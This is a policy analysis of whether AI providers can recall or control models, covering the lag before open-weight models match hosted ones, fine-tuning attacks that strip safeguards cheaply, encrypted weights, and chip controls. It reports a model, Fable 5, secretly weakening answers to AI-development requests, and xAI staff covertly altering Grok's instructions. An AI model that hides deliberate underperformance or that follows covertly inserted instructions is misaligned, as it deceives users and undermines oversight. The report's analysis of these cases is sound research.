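| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
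| *How far behind are open models?* | Various | General, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various | General, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to distrust the shorter estimates. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Edwards and Emberson suspect that makers of open models do this more aggressively. Their main estimate also favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up when it is slightly worse but statistically hard to distinguish. Requiring the open model to score higher raised the estimated lag from four months to six.

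They add that leading companies don't always release their best models, so the true gap may be wider. This matters less for a recall, which concerns a model that people could already use.

AISI's result depends on the type of hacking test. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them and they included no active defenders. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

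The estimates also disagree about the trend. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so in its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, from three months in the earlier version, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, to four months in the later one.

All these methods measure how old a hosted model is when an open one matches it, but a company considering a recall needs to know when an open model will match its newest one. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used and Fable 5 scored 60, and past lags couldn't show when an open model would reach 60. AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

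About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that the openly available GLM-5.3 could also build a complete exploit by itself. But when the security company Irregular tested it on 13 complex attack scenarios, GLM-5.3 completed only three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though the leading models did better. An open model may therefore match a hosted one at building single exploits well before it can carry out a long attack.

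### How much time the lag leaves

The lag limits how long a recall can keep an ability from the public. If an equally capable open-weight model appears *L* months after the hosted model's release, and the provider withdraws the hosted model *a* months after release, the recall keeps the ability from the public for at most *L* − *a* months. If *a* is larger than *L*, the recall doesn't keep the ability from the public at all.

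| Provider withdraws the model after | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | About 4 months | About 7 months | About 10 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | None | 1 month | 4 months |

The first row is roughly the case of Fable 5. The second might apply to a company that took eight weeks to notice a problem, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal. A provider that discovers a danger late has less of the period in which withdrawing the model would help most. That period was also limited in the earlier expected-harm example, where the arrival of equivalent models after 90 days reduced the advantage of hosting.

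If open-weight developers rely on distilling the newest hosted models, recalling one might slow them in catching up, because they could no longer collect its answers to train on. The effect would be small if they had already distilled that model or didn't need it.

Withdrawing the hosted model may also continue to hinder people who lack the hardware or skill to run an open equivalent. Price is unlikely to stop them. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro made less progress. Hardware is only a temporary obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best AI systems within a year.

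### American companies that use Chinese models

Businesses as well as attackers are adopting open-weight models, and some US politicians want the power to undo this. On 20 November 2026, Republican committee chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar released a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). They warn that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The committees investigated the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

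Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on an American company's servers, and one assistant built on them handles about 80,000 customer-service exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer for its model. Because Alibaba doesn't control Airbnb's copies, it can't cut Airbnb off, and it couldn't repair those copies if somebody found a dangerous fault in Qwen.

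The chairs compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about the companies' equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the central warning that removing Chinese models once they become established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

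In their foreword, however, the chairs apply those figures to earlier foreign technology such as Huawei's. They write only that replacing models built from Chinese ones "can take months of work". Months seem more plausible for a company that knows where it uses a model. It has to fine-tune a substitute, test it and adjust the software around it, but it doesn't have to replace equipment on radio masts. Finding the models is harder, because a developer can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling buyers where it came from.

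The chairs want the US to build its own cheap open-weight models, and the first group of recommendations in their report is titled "Build the American Alternative". *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's announcement of the report, said that the committees had also examined whether US policy leaves companies choosing between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A high estimate of the cost of removal helps the case for government support. The committees also consulted American AI developers, which compete with the Chinese ones.

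None of the three companies immediately replied to Smalley's request for comment. Z.ai had already argued generally against restricted access when it launched GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced cyber-defence tools, instead of a few companies controlling them.

The chairs' strongest evidence of danger is about attackers. They write that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite reports that someone used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. If the attacker ran a private copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have cut off access by closing an account.

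### Responses that remain after an escape

The original developer can ask websites to remove copies, and can threaten legal action if the model has a restrictive licence. Takedowns work best in the first hours, before many people have the file. After that, they mostly deter people who won't search for a copy elsewhere.

Governments and developers can also press cloud companies not to run a particular model, or to watch for signs of an attack. A host in another country may not cooperate, and the pressure will stop working once a model with the same ability can run on a home computer. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities reportedly doesn't cover open-source models so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

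The House chairs recommend an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product, as a food label lists ingredients. If a model proved dangerous, its users could find their copies and replace them. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Neither measure would affect criminals, who don't disclose the software they use.

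Defenders can instead remove the weaknesses that a model would exploit. This works whichever model the attacker has, including a stolen one that nobody knows about. Mythos Preview's early users had about five months to find flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. For biological threats, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders and refuse suspicious ones without knowing which model helped the customer.

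Fixing software also carries a risk, because the fix reveals where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

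Open models can help with this work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence against OpenAI's models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI called that overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both points can be true, depending on the defender. A large software company can use an open model to find and repair flaws within days, but a hospital must wait for the repair and then install it on machines that it can't easily switch off.

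### Measuring the time that revocation buys

The lag estimates would be more useful for recall decisions if they tracked specific dangerous abilities. Testers could write private tasks for one ability, such as building a complete exploit, and record when a hosted model first passes. They would then give the same tasks to each new open-weight model, after removing its safeguards and seriously trying to bring out its best performance. AISI's tests come closest to this, but one institute with a small set of simulated networks can't establish how much the lag varies between abilities.

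To learn how long withdrawn models survive, researchers could list every model that developers removed from Hugging Face in a given year and search for copies after a week, a month and a year. Identical files are easy to recognise by their digital fingerprints. Fine-tuned versions are harder to recognise because training changes the fingerprint, so researchers would have to compare the weights themselves. A complete list would include obscure models that nobody saved, and so correct the impression from famous cases like LLaMA and WizardLM-2 that withdrawn models usually survive.

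The June suspension could show whether people switch to other models when they lose one. Companies that host open-weight models could compare how many hacking-related requests they received before, during and after the 18 days when Fable 5 was offline. A sharp rise during the suspension would suggest that the order moved some of this activity to open-weight models. Hosts wouldn't see people who ran a model on their own machines, so the true shift could be larger.

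A head start is valuable only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic and its partners know which of the 10,000 or more vulnerabilities they found with Mythos Preview had patches by the end of August, when Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights, and they could estimate how many users had installed those patches. If most of the vulnerabilities were still open by then, the five-month head start protected far fewer people than one would expect from the number found.

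## Whether control can be built into weights that leave the provider

A developer that releases a model's weights can try to keep some control by attaching legal conditions to them, by training the model so that dangerous abilities are hard to restore, or by encrypting the weights so that they run only with a key that expires. Governments can also require controls in the chips that run large models. Encryption comes closest to the control a provider has over a hosted model, but it fails completely once anyone extracts the weights.

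### Licences that reserve a right to restrict use

CompVis (2022), the research group that helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, released it under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence. The licence lets people use, modify and share the model but forbids a list of harmful uses. Its seventh clause reserves the developer's right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that breaks the licence, and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

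As written, the clause covers both revoking the model and changing its behaviour. But CompVis cannot restrict a copy remotely, because the weights contain nothing that connects to CompVis or carries out its instructions. It could go to court, but it would first have to find out who was breaking the licence, and it gets no record of images made on a home computer. The duty to update is just as hard to enforce, and a later version of the licence, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped it. The licence for BigCode's programming models still reserves the right to restrict use remotely, according to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB.

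*BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a supportive guide to the original version of the licence, argues that the restrictions deter misuse even without active enforcement, because the developer could always enforce them. It concedes that for some misuse "the mere presence of the restrictions" might not be enough.

Deterrence is most plausible for a company that can be traced and has something to lose. Better detection would help a little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical tests that can show whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights. A developer could use these tests to recognise a published copy under a new name, but not one kept on a private machine.

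### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A developer can instead try to make a model that stays safe whoever has it. Researchers call this *tamper resistance* and usually measure it by how much further training an attacker needs to restore a dangerous ability. The standard is higher than for unlearning in a hosted model, because the developer can't rely on a classifier if the ability comes back.

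Most defences so far have been applied to a finished model, and they have mostly failed. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model has processed a batch of examples.

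*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on a larger scale. It subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a fully compliant and convincing answer. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that loses its abilities is of little use to an attacker. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of Llama 3 to which researchers had added special defences.

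Those defences teach a model to refuse, or scramble what it knows. A more promising approach is to stop the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Before training, they searched the text for terms associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. In another, they used a small AI classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and kept those it classed as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

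The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons and about as well as before on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier defences. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the older defences.

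*Deep Ignorance* tested only small models, and only with questions about relatively harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. A filtered model could still answer when its prompt included a passage containing the answer, which matters because many models can now search the web. Adding an older defence helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together.

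Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would also be cheap, at less than $100 of computing. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text, and getting that text may be the main obstacle. The harmless stand-in data and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that assembling data on a dangerous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, though nobody knows how much of that work an attacker could skip.

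Maiwald and colleagues experimented with protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how such proteins behave, with little effect on other proteins. The gap grew as the models got larger. But the researchers restored the lost performance in their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, for at most about $80 of computing.

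Two other studies from 2026 used medicine as a harmless stand-in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. It was also ten times more resistant to later training than a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

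In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by using some of the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 20 times as much medical text to undo the effect as with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold for their smallest model, so the method may work better on even larger models. But the attacker still needed only about 2 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the model's training data.

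Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering would work for hacking, the ability at issue in the Fable 5 dispute, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They add that one attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective, so the details of the filter seem to matter.

Even if this approach worked perfectly, the developer would have to decide what to remove before training starts, and it couldn't change the published copies if somebody discovered a different danger later. It also couldn't make exceptions for vetted researchers. Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible compromise, in which training confines a risky ability to a small part of the weights. The developer could then delete that part from the public copy and host the full model for people it trusts.

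### Encrypted weights and expiring keys

Encryption could allow a provider to change its mind later. It relies on *confidential computing*, in which a chip sets aside a protected area that even the computer's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read. The process for a model would work like this:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and gives the customer the file. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the encrypted model as inert until it reaches approved hardware.
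2. The customer's computer loads the provider's software into the protected area. The hardware measures that software and signs the result with a secret that the chip's maker can vouch for. This proof of identity is called *attestation*.
3. The provider's server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software. If both are correct, it sends a decryption key that only the protected area can read.
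4. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.
5. The key expires after a set time. The software asks the server for a new one, and if the server refuses, it deletes the old key and the decrypted weights.

*Amulet* (2025) describes the steps from the encrypted download to the delivery of the key, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how recent Nvidia chips perform the attestation. A provider can add the expiry date itself because it writes the software that receives the key.

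To revoke the model, the provider would stop renewing the key. To change the model's behaviour, it would renew the key only for customers who had installed the new version. It could also build a safety classifier into the approved software. Removing the classifier would change the measurement, so the server would withhold the next key.

This control is slower than control over a hosted model. Suppose the software renews a 30-day key every day. If the customer's connection fails, the model keeps working for about 30 days, which is useful on a ship or in a remote hospital. But a customer the provider has just cut off can also keep using the model for about 30 days. A one-hour key would make revocation nearly as fast as for a hosted model, but honest customers would lose the model after an hour without a connection. The software also needs a clock that the customer can't turn back.

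The best evidence for the scheme is that the hardware exists and is fast enough. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that protection slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all. In October 2026, Nvidia introduced a version that lets leading developers run protected models on servers owned by cloud companies or customers, according to Sina. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt such tools.

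The protected area also hides users' requests, so a hospital could use the model without showing patients' records to the provider. The provider would learn that the hardware was genuine and the software approved, but it wouldn't see what anyone asked unless the approved software reported it.

The weakest point is that the customer has the machine. Designers of confidential computing mainly wanted to protect a cloud company's customers from spying through software, and according to the survey, they gave up resistance to physical attack to keep the hardware fast. *CloakLM* (2026) adds that the weights sit unencrypted in the graphics chip's memory, protected only by access rules, because encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. These compromises are reasonable when a reputable cloud company guards the building, but much riskier when the machine is in the hands of the customer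 the provider wants to keep out.

If an attacker breaks the hardware's protection, a fake machine might pass the identity check and receive a key. The chip maker could then issue a fix, and the provider could refuse keys to chips without it. Neither measure would help if the attacker had already copied the decrypted weights, because that copy would need no key and would never expire. The provider would then be in the same position as Meta after the LLaMA leak.

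The risk grows with the number of customers, because a single leak is enough to lose control of the weights. If each site had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, ten sites would have about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and 200 sites about 87%. Encryption therefore suits a few known customers far better than the general public. Where customers run the model themselves, it would be a real improvement on a contract alone, although a customer such as the Pentagon might refuse software that the provider could switch off.

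Some researchers want to bring similar protection to ordinary devices. *Amulet* keeps the key in a protected area of the phone or laptop and scrambles the weights before the unprotected graphics chip processes them. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to a single device, so that a copied file wouldn't run elsewhere. That could discourage casual copying, but each device would give an attacker another chance to extract the weights.

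A developer could avoid protected hardware by keeping a small part of the model on its own server, so that the customer's copy couldn't produce an answer without it. The developer could then revoke the model immediately, but the model would be slower and would never work offline. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part. Another method lets a computer calculate with encrypted weights without decrypting them, but it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. Casper and colleagues expect tying models to particular hardware to be useful only in niche applications.

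### Controls in the chips

Large models need powerful chips that few companies make, so some proposals put the control in the hardware. A location check would show whether a chip had been moved somewhere it isn't allowed. In one version, the chip answers signals from servers in known places, and the delay shows the greatest distance it could be from each server. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 km away, because light covers about 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to travel both ways. An expiring chip licence would go further, because the chip would slow down or stop unless its maker or a government renewed the licence.

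The US Chip Security Act is mainly about location. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have some way of showing whether anyone has diverted them illegally, such as a signal from the chip or a periodic inspection. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that owners could hide the evidence if they knew when inspectors were coming.

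The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. Citing Bloomberg, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that the text includes the act and two other bills limiting exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Both chambers still had to vote, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

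People disagree about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to questions about his account.

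Nvidia publicly objects to off switches. When the bill was new, it left room for later measures such as remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. Nvidia replied in August 2025, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that such a switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence reduced trust in the technology.

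Nvidia's security argument against a kill switch is good, even though the company sells chips around the world and would lose business if foreign customers feared one. The same chips run medical scanners and air-traffic systems, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could do enormous damage. The argument is much weaker against a location check, because a chip can report where it is without giving anyone the power to turn it off.

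Neither control would let a developer recall a particular model. A location check doesn't show what the chip is running, and an expired chip licence would stop everything on the chip, harmful or not. The bill also covers only exported chips, so it wouldn't affect an American who misused an open-weight model in the United States. Engineers could in theory make chips with one model's weights built into the metal. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes this as extremely restrictive, partly because the designs of leading models keep changing.

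| Approach | Can someone revoke the model later? | Can the developer change its behaviour later? | Does it work offline? | What happens to users' privacy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Only by legal action against a known user | Only if the user installs a new version | Yes | The developer sees nothing |
| Safeguards that resist fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | The developer sees nothing |
| Encrypted weights | Yes, when the key expires, unless the weights have leaked | Yes, by requiring a new version before renewal | Until the key expires | Requests can stay hidden, but the provider knows which machines run the model |
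| Chip location check | No | No | Only between checks, if the chip must send signals | Reveals the chip's location |
| Expiring chip licence | Not one model, only everything on the chip | No | Until the licence expires | Depends on what the chip reports at renewal |

### Tests by people who want to break the controls

The gap between what inventors of defences report and what other researchers find is a good reason to have outsiders do the testing. They could easily test a location check by secretly moving some chips, leaving others in place, and counting how many moves the system detected and how many false alarms it raised.

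A useful test of safeguards that resist fine-tuning would measure how much it costs to defeat them. Testers would restore a harmless ability that stands in for a dangerous one and record the full cost, including the data and expert help that an estimate of $100 leaves out. They would also let the model search for information, as a real user would. As in the marginal-risk test, they would compare the total with the cost of getting the same ability from an unprotected open-weight model.

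Encrypted weights need a stricter test. The provider would put a harmless model on machines that the testers own, let them use it for a while, and then refuse to renew the key. The testers would have several months, a published budget and permission to take the machines apart. The scheme would pass if they could neither get an answer from the model after the key expired nor produce a readable copy of the weights. A single success would mean the scheme had failed at that budget, because the testers could then copy the readable weights as often as they liked.

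## Who gains power from the ability to revoke, and what checks it

An expiring key would let a provider disable a dangerous model on a customer's own machines, but it would also let the provider cut off a customer it disliked. Other corrections can be misused too. For example, a company that can retrain a model to refuse questions about nerve gas can also retrain it to praise a politician.

A provider has power over the people who use its models, the wider public who read what the models write, and competitors whose products or research depend on those models. Providers and governments can have power over each other, because a government may rely on a provider's models but can also give the provider orders.

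### Changing what the public reads

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on X, the social network Musk also controls. In 2025, people at xAI changed Grok's instructions at least three times in ways the company later disowned.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. xAI removed the line.

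Early on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said the change broke its policies and had bypassed its usual review, but didn't say who was responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop staff from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

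Those promises didn't prevent a worse incident in July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to the software around the model. It said outdated code had given Grok unsuitable instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

The February and May cases are good evidence that one person can quickly change what a chatbot tells a very large audience without retraining the model. They provide little evidence that such a change can alter what people believe, because the results were so crude that users noticed and mocked them. A chatbot that described one party's policies slightly more warmly than another's would be much harder to detect. No outside investigator has confirmed xAI's explanations of the two cases.

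### Fable 5's hidden limits

A provider can also use a hidden change against competitors. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it published a 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. One paragraph covered requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems for training large models. Goldman reported that Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user". By contrast, users who triggered the cybersecurity or biology classifiers saw a notice that a weaker model was answering.

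Anthropic said that enforcing the restriction through safeguards would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". A restriction only in the contract would hold back only honest developers. Secrecy may also have made the limits harder to get around, because a person who sees a refusal can reword the request until it works.

But secrecy made the limits more harmful to everyone else. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who gets a deliberately weak answer may conclude that a good idea doesn't work, or publish a faulty result.

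The criticism began within hours. Lambert, the open-model researcher, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. But in March Ball had been among the people who filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

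Howard, of fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He argued that AI would continue to advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the limits would also affect people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

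Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but most traffic has nothing to do with AI development. If one request in a thousand concerned AI development, 0.03% of all traffic would equal 30% of those requests. Judging how much the limits hindered Anthropic's rivals would require the company to publish the share of AI-development requests it weakened.

By the day after the launch, Anthropic had decided to make the limits visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. The restriction itself remained, so Howard's objection still applies. Anthropic may sincerely believe that less careful developers would misuse the help, but limiting that help also protects its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell from the restriction which motive mattered more.

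### OpenAI and Cursor

A provider can also cut off a competitor openly. The programming tool Cursor lets customers choose between several companies' models. After SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to buy Cursor, OpenAI decided that Cursor would lose access to OpenAI's models on 12 November. Moon (2026) reported this on 29 August in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, so Cursor's customers had at least 75 days to prepare.

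A company might understandably not want to supply a rival, because every customer's request would pass through the rival's software, and the rival could collect the answers to train its own model. Cursor's customers had done nothing wrong, but they could use OpenAI's models through other tools, so the decision threatened Cursor's business more than its customers' work.

Other developers have had less warning. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude while OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy Windsurf, the maker of another programming tool. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company got less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

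Neither decision was a response to a dangerous fault. American competition law lets a company choose its customers, with narrow exceptions. A business that builds a product on one provider's model therefore has little protection against losing access if one of that provider's rivals buys the business.

### The Pentagon's fear of losing Claude in wartime

Governments worry about the same dependence, and they have more ways to respond. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

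That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons in this way, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do.

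On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

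In a four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The district court noted that Michael had described no attempt by Anthropic to stop that use of Claude, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

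### What Anthropic can do to a deployed copy

Claude Gov is a customer-run deployment, so Anthropic has much less control over it than over Claude on its own website. Judge Rita Lin examined how much less, and on 27 August she ruled that the designation under the first law was illegal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the following facts undisputed:

- Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it afterwards.
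- The deployed model is static. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the customer has to replace the old one with it.
- Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.
- Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude. A monitor gives requests a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block anything.
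- The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons exists only in the contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

These findings rely on Anthropic's own sworn evidence, but that evidence is fairly convincing. The government had the software on its own systems and could have contradicted the company if it was wrong. Instead, it backed away from its claim about a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't fully inspect.

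Lin also doubted that the government really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Agencies later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising them.

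A static copy can still fail to do what its user wants. If Anthropic trained a model to refuse certain tasks, the delivered copy would still refuse them, and in principle a developer could train a model to fail only in particular circumstances. The Pentagon's tests are supposed to find such behaviour, and the government's record included no explanation of why those tests would be inadequate.

With an expiring key, Anthropic could have recalled Claude Gov after a theft, but Michael would have been right that the company could disable the model during a war.

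### The appeals court's different answer

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The case concerns a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly than the law in Lin's case, which covers the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Under the 2018 law, the risk is that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, including to deny its use.

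In April, the judges asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, according to Jones Walker, a law firm. Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas replied for the majority that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes him. The majority also accepted that Anthropic acted with noble intentions, but held that the definition does not require a bad motive.

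The majority pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. At least one case was less alarming than that suggests. Lin's order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and says that Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem.

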